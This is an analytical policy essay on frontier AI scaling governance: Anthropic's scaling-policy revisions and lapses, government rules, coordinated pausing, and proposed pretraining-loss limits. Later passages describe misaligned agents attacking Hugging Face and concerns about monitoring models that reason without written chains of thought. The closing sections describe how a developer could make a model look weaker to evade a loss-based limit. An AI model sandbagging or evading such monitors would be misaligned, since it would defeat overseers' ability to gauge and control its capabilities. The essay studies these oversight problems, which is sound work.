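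Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later saw it more positively. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. But they thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report finding the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if the company carried on.

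They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. By then, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also made at least some of their safeguards conditional on their rivals' behaviour. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warns in its policy that its adoption of the framework may depend on what others do.

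### How well Anthropic followed its own rules

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
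- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic concluded that all four problems posed minimal risk. That is clearly true of the three-day delay, since effective compute growing tenfold a year would increase by only about 2 percent in that time. The last two problems are more serious, because the safety margin exists partly to cover weak elicitation. If both affect the same test, a reassuring score is very weak evidence of safety. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, because an outsider could not have discovered most of it.

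The changes Anthropic made shortly before its rules would have taken effect are harder to assess. The policy's revision list and the company's announcements together show three examples.

Anthropic had promised to define its next set of thresholds and tests before starting work that required the stronger safeguards known as ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to have those tests ready, and committed instead to reconsider its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop theft by employees who could get access to systems that process a model's parameters. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came much more from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards than from a few employees stealing a model. That is plausible, but it would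 have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

Before version 3, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3 removed the threshold and the requirement attached to it, but by then Anthropic had voluntarily published a report analysing the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

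**Before the August 2026 Risk Report.** On 8 July Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the new wording, a constant or slowing rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. METR thought that, a week after this revision, the company might already have crossed the threshold.

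Anthropic recorded all these changes and gave reasons for most of them, which is more than many companies do. But it changed several rules just before they would have been difficult or expensive to follow. A reader who compares only the latest policy with the latest results will miss this and find nearly complete compliance.

Compliance with the newer reporting duties has been better so far. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, 171 days after it introduced the first and within the six-month limit. METR reviewed the models as they stood on 15 July, 30 days before publication, the longest gap the July amendment permits.

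The second report also disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers are central to the safeguards that Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its competitors do. Anthropic reported the lapse, as its policy requires, but the reporting requirement doesn't help it find lapses sooner.

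Outside review has had some effect. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as they had discussed. The policy requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not request one for the August report, so the policy did not require METR's reviews of that report. thezvi also questions why the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk.

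### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without that help. This doubling must plausibly be due in large part to AI, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

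*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the document Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

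In the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic concludes that the model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

Acting on a forecast is good practice, because most measures of acceleration lag behind the research that caused it. But outsiders cannot check this forecast. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much it expects progress to speed up, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who didn't read the filing could easily have missed the news.

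Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research and regular alignment assessments. The company also wants to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models. It recommends that the whole industry protect its models against state-backed theft, but does not commit to doing so alone. In the filing, Anthropic adds only that it is still "evaluating the implications".

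The delay promised for a company in the lead probably does not apply either. It would require Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is next to Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It is also unclear whether the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, must have an external review. That rule applies to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has not said that any of its models qualifies.

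Version 2.2 would have demanded more, but would also have been harder to trigger. Its highest research threshold required effective compute to grow in one year by as much as it had grown in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that average by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 from compute, 2.8 from algorithms and 3 from post-training:

$$4.2 \times 2.8 \times 3 \approx 35, \qquad 35^2 \approx 1{,}200.$$

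Anthropic rounded this to a thousandfold. If a company's effective compute had been growing tenfold a year and its rate of progress then doubled, its effective compute would grow only a hundredfold a year. That would meet the 2026 definition, provided AI was a major cause, but fall short of the earlier one by a factor of ten. A company that met the earlier definition would need at least security against theft by states, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. The 2026 definition is easier to meet, but Anthropic requires less of itself when it is met.

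### How outside researchers graded the policies

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues published grades for twelve companies' policies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries and grouped them under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance of the whole process. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent.

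Nearly all the policies had the same three gaps. They did not put a number on how much risk was acceptable, did not specify which abilities would require a pause in development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. Campos had complained about the first gap in 2023, but he was also one of the graders, so the result does not independently confirm his view. Someone who doubts that methods from aviation or nuclear power suit AI would probably choose different criteria and might give higher marks.

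That objection weakens the 52 percent figure less than it may seem to. Wherever the passing mark should be, the figure means that companies could improve a great deal by copying practices a competitor already follows, so they can't dismiss all of the missing practices as impractical.

The grades measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company can score well while ignoring its policy. The grades also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably lose marks for its weaker promise to pause and gain some for the Risk Reports.

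## What governments have asked for

A company can rewrite its own policy, so several governments have set expectations. For a developer that scales in steps, the main question is whether each one requires new tests as scale rises or only before release.

Most government requests focus on release. The UK, the EU and the White House have also called for testing or monitoring during training, but they let the developer decide when. None of the instruments below sets a multiple by which compute can grow before a developer must test again.

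| Instrument | Who it covers | When testing should happen | New tests as scale rises? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK *Emerging Processes*, October 2023 | Frontier companies | Before, during and after training, and after release | Suggested, with no interval | None |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Models above $10^{26}$ FLOP | No set time; companies reported their results | No | Binding until January 2025 |
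| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | Before release; before and during training "as appropriate" | If the company thinks it appropriate | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Light tests throughout; full tests before release | Yes, at points the developer chooses | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
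| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers above $10^{26}$ FLOP, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As the company's own framework provides | No | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | As the company's own framework provides | No | Law |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | No | Law |
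| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Monitoring during training and deployment | In principle, with no interval | Voluntary |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public | Before launch | No | Law, plus voluntary guidance |

### The early documents

The earliest of these is also one of the closest to staged scaling. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) came out shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The government offered it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of leading companies and told readers not to treat it as policy. It suggested tests at four points:

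1. Before training, test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous abilities change with size.
2. During pretraining and fine-tuning, test at checkpoints chosen in advance and look for errors in the predictions. The results could lead the company to pause or adjust the run.
3. After training, test extensively before release, with more effort for riskier releases.
4. After release, test at regular intervals, especially after a major update.

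The UK government suggested lower "buffer thresholds" as a safety margin, to trigger action before a model reaches a dangerous level. It also wanted thresholds precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

The document asked companies to prepare for a pause by warning customers that they might lose access and by planning how to limit the disruption. This is sensible, because a developer whose customers expect uninterrupted service will find it harder to pause. But the document did not specify the interval between checkpoints or the size of the buffer, so a company could have followed it with one checkpoint and a tiny buffer.

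In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order that covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ FLOP if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, security measures and red-teaming results to the federal government. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, noted that the reporting requirements applied to systems more advanced than any that existed at the time.

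The order required companies to report test results, but it did not specify when to test. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect reports every quarter, which still would not have specified when to test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close their models were to reaching them. In the extreme, they would not develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

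That promise covered training as well as release, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided when testing was appropriate. The commitments did set a deadline of February 2025 for companies to publish their frontier safety policies.

Later summits put less emphasis on safety. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", while the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 focused heavily on AI safety.

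### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 17 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also consider other technical criteria, as Mondaq's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* explains. Breaking the rules can cost a company €15 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is higher. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

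A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), distinguishes light evaluations from a full risk assessment.

Signatories to the Code run light evaluations throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that they must describe and justify in a written framework. They can base these points on training compute, elapsed time, stage of development, who has access, the computation spent on each answer, or the model's tools. The evaluations can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous testing.

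Signatories must complete the full assessment before putting the model on the EU market, and repeat it if something seriously undermines its conclusions. They also update their report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

The Code requires tests as scale rises, but the developer chooses the size of the step. One company could test after every fourfold increase and another after every hundredfold increase, as long as each gave a justification that the EU's AI Office accepted. A developer could also go from $10^{25}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP without a full assessment if it released nothing along the way and no light evaluation gave a worrying result.

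The deadlines are more helpful to a staged process. Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under the Code, it must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying. A developer planning a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP knows from the start that it will cross the threshold, so it should have written down its trigger points within about six weeks.

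Signatories also promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept but have to define their risk levels in advance, which makes it harder to change them just before a release. Developers can still revise the framework if they record what changed and why.

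The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for later gains in ability, weak elicitation and failed safeguards, but it doesn't specify the margin's size. Either a twofold or a sixfold margin could comply, although signatories have to explain their choice to the AI Office.

Earlier drafts of the code had more numbers. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) proposed "key performance indicators", but those for the safety framework only measured whether the paperwork was complete. One was the percentage of risk levels with a description of safeguards, with a target of 100 percent. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators, which was a small loss because a company with poor thresholds could have scored full marks on them.

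The second draft also called for developers to name "intermediary milestones", measurable changes they expected before a model reached the next risk level. These were close to the written forecast that a staged process needs, because an outsider could have checked whether models were advancing faster than predicted. The final Code calls only for an estimate of when the developer will exceed the highest risk level its models have reached, and a general description of how its models might change over the next six months. It lists training compute as one possible basis for a trigger point, but doesn't specify by what multiple compute would have to grow.

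The Code reduces the work for models that are similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the others, it has little more to do for the smaller two. This makes sense for models released together, but it does not help the developer decide whether to train a larger one.

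### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. Covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

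These developers publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They also send the state a summary of any assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. As under Biden's order, the schedule applies only to reports, so a company that assessed nothing for three months would have nothing to send.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But this rewards vague promises, because it is much harder to prove that a company failed to test "regularly" than that it failed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

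New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. They may improve compliance, but if effective compute grows a hundredfold a year, a company could take three fourfold scaling steps between one audit and the next.

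### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a broader voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier systems. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others urged the president to publish the framework. While it was unpublished, outsiders could not tell whether the reviews covered partly trained models.

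On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not access other systems in unintended ways.
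- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the fixes.

The first layer covers models during training, which makes the accord broader than the three state laws. But it does not specify how often to test, how much effort to put into a test, or which result should stop a run.

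The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed on the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
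| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

An auditor hired in December will have no minimum standards to check against until the end of January. Stan notes that auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline it has and train a much larger model before an auditor reported anything.

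Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. The companies accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked.

### China

China's binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under technical guidance from 2024, the company should have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The questions mostly concern prohibited content, so a pass is little evidence of whether a model can hack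 or help make weapons.

The guidance closest to staged scaling is voluntary. China's cybersecurity standards committee revised its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers loss of control and recommends managing risks throughout a system's life, but it does not set a compute threshold at which extra measures apply. In November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could include tests during training, which the binding rules do not require.

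### Fixed thresholds and repeated triggers

Most government figures for compute are fixed thresholds that determine which developers or models the rules cover. They do not determine when a developer should test again, because that requires a repeated trigger, such as every fourfold increase in compute or every six months.

A developer that scales from $10^{25}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP crosses the EU's threshold once, at the start. If its methods stay the same, a fourfold trigger would require further tests at $4 \times 10^{25}$, $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ and $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, before the final model is tested. Lowering the EU's threshold would cover more developers but would not add any of these tests.

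Fixed thresholds also become outdated, and it is not obvious whether to raise or lower them. The Code's drafters expected to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time, but interface, a European think tank, estimated that the $10^{25}$ threshold would cover about 33 models. One provider can have several models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The chairs who led the drafting have suggested raising the threshold to $10^{26}$.

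A single compute threshold cannot both cover only the leaders and cover every model with a certain dangerous ability. To cover only the leaders, the threshold has to rise with the compute they use, which at the estimated growth of 4.1-fold a year means a tenfold increase about every 20 months. Covering every model with a certain dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold over time, because better methods reach that ability with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need only $10^{25}$ in about two years.

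California and New York also use revenue thresholds, which spare small companies most of the paperwork. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded company could train a frontier model before it had sold much.

A repeated trigger avoids some of these problems because it is based on how much each model differs from the last one the same developer tested. If the developer measures effective compute, the trigger also accounts for better methods. But it cannot replace a fixed threshold, because a student who makes a tiny model four times bigger should not have to hire red-teamers. A good law would use a fixed threshold to determine which developers must test their models and a repeated trigger to determine when.

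### Detailed rules or broad duties

A government that wanted such a trigger could either write the number into a rule, or require developers to test "at appropriate intervals" and then judge for itself whether they had.

According to Schuett and colleagues, detailed rules make it clearer to developers what they must do and are easier and cheaper to enforce than broad duties, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad duties adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which practices work best.

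The researchers recommended starting mostly with broad duties, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, while governments urgently built up expertise. The rules could become more detailed over time. This advice rests on several assumptions, including these:

- People do not yet understand the risks well, and many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest.
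- Regulators know too little to write good detailed rules, but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate.

Anyone who rejects these assumptions, they wrote, might prefer more detailed rules.

Events since 2024 support much of this. A law that required tests only when raw compute increased would not have required tests of GPT-5, and a law that named particular biology tests would now require some from which developers no longer learn much. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposals in a House task force's earlier AI report, according to Duball. If he is right, even broad recommendations can go out of date quickly.

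The assumption about incentives also looks sound. The three leading companies have dropped numerical triggers for testing from their own policies. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that its executives had called for faster testing. This evidence is a strong reason to combine broad duties with close oversight, as the researchers recommended. The White House accord has broad duties but no regulator to judge whether companies meet them.

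Lawsuits provide some oversight, and OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in. But a court usually considers a developer's testing after somebody has been harmed. A lawsuit may make the next company more careful, but it comes too late to prevent a dangerous scaling step.

Companies have reasonable objections to detailed rules. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, complained that a draft of the EU Code was "highly prescriptive" about how to set up evaluation teams, and warned that requirements beyond those in the AI Act would put signatories at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is important for a voluntary code, which companies can refuse to sign, but matters less for a law that binds everyone. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the Code is valuable because it turns the Act's general requirements into concrete standards.

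The choice can differ between requirements, as Schuett and colleagues stress. A detailed rule suits the timing of tests better than their content. Good tests change every few months, and designing them takes expertise that most regulators lack. Checking whether a developer tested before its next fourfold increase takes far less expertise.

A regulator could require full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every six months, whichever came first, and impose only a broad duty to make those tests rigorous. Developers would have to disclose how they estimate effective compute, because they could delay a test by choosing a method that gives low estimates. The six-month limit would catch some of the errors in these estimates, but it would have to get shorter if progress sped up. The law should therefore make the numbers binding but leave them to be set in guidance that the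 regulator can change quickly.

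## Limits shared by all leading developers

A company that pauses alone to test its model can lose ground to its rivals. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a rival that keeps scaling during a three-month pause increases its effective compute by 78 percent, and at hundredfold growth the rival roughly triples it. The pause may not make the world much safer, because the most capable model could then belong to a less cautious company.

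If all the leading companies stopped at the same point, none would fall behind, so each might accept a shared limit that it would refuse to adopt alone. But the companies would have to agree on what to measure, let somebody check the measurements, and decide in advance what happens to a company that exceeds the limit.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

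1. Developers evaluate their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests all participants' models, and every participant pauses if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

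Shared limits reduce the competitive disadvantage of looking for danger. Normally, a company that tests thoroughly and finds a danger has to stop while its rivals continue, but under shared limits the rivals stop too. However, one company's false alarm also stops everyone. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm at a given step, the chance of at least one is 23 percent.

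Antitrust law is a major obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. The scheme also depends entirely on the tests, so nobody pauses if no company's tests can detect a new ability. Some of the proposals from 2026 avoid this problem by setting a limit on the models themselves, which would apply even if no test found a dangerous ability.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

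Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve, so that safeguards can keep up. It became a popular cause in July 2026 with an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,134 AI company staff according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). So many people may have signed partly because the letter requested tools, which is easier to support than slowing down by a particular amount.

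In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the case in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents would do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

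Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are much better subjects for study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees.
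- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, put them through tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems, and would pace frontier development as a whole. The first three principles would help outsiders see what a company is doing, and the last two would restrict what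 it does.

Anthropic voluntarily postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, six weeks of growth would raise it by about 30 percent. At hundredfold a year, the increase would be about 70 percent. Delaying that growth is a real sacrifice, but either increase is considerably smaller than one fourfold step. Anthropic also already had an internal model well ahead of anything it had released.

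On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

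Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules partly so that cautious companies would not be left behind, and wrote that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check it, or what the penalty for crossing it would be. They did suggest measuring progress by a method Pachocki had set out eight days earlier.

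### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Pachocki argued that most methods in AI only use intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so progress in prediction is the main thing to watch. Pretraining loss summarises that progress in one number. It doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, it might signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

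OpenAI published its models' losses on code kept out of training. They fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and had reached about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If these losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, compared with about 2.7 for GPT-3.5.

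Under the proposal, which Davidmanheim quotes at length, developers would agree on how to evaluate models in this range and red-team the safety cases for them by the time anyone first uses the models. They would also commit not to cross a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Later limits would follow in the same way.

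Linking the limit to monitoring makes sense, because OpenAI's own research found that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning. But the milestone still needs a definition that outsiders can test. "A successor to chain-of-thought monitors" could mean a method that catches 99 percent of planted sabotage in a blind trial or just a promising paper, and a company eager to continue would prefer the weaker standard.

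There may be little time to write that definition. OpenAI's November model has already closed nearly half the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's loss and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then dropped quickly. The loss fell from about 0.91 to 0.732 in 11 months, an average of 0.016 a month. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two months after its November model.

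*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties with such a limit. Losses are hard to compare between companies. They don't correspond to any particular danger. They miss progress made outside pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

The floor matters because extra compute shrinks only the part of the loss above it. Suppose the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.65, this removes 40 percent of the loss above it. If the floor is 0.30, it removes only 5 percent. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, the fall would take about 165 times as much compute with the higher floor, but only 1.7 times as much with the lower one. Limits that look evenly spaced could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

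It is no easier to predict a model's abilities from its loss. The same blog post quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This makes it hard to choose a specific limit. It also supports having one, because developers who can't predict which capabilities will appear in the next range of loss have good reason to stop and test their models before entering it.

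### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and that loss is an excellent research tool. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

**Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.** The table lists OpenAI's published losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

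| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

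Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast from about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely changed during most of that period, so a limit on loss would have missed one of the largest accelerations on record.

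Pachocki also asked for limits based on "other measurements," so this is an objection to using loss alone. Loss has also become more informative about OpenAI's models since early 2026, because pretraining is improving again. But METR found that OpenAI's scores on the public index had not accelerated nearly as much as its loss, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

**Companies can make the loss look worse.** Developers have an incentive to inflate their scores on most benchmarks, but a limit gives them a reason to make their models look weaker. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and leaving a mismatch between the format of the training data and the test. These could raise the measured loss without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse one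 does the company almost no harm.

Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is, because the logarithm of a zero probability is infinite. A much subtler flaw would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a model could predict a certain symbol almost perfectly but instead gives it a one-in-a-million probability, and the symbol makes up one token in 500. Each occurrence adds about 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.028, almost the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's November model.

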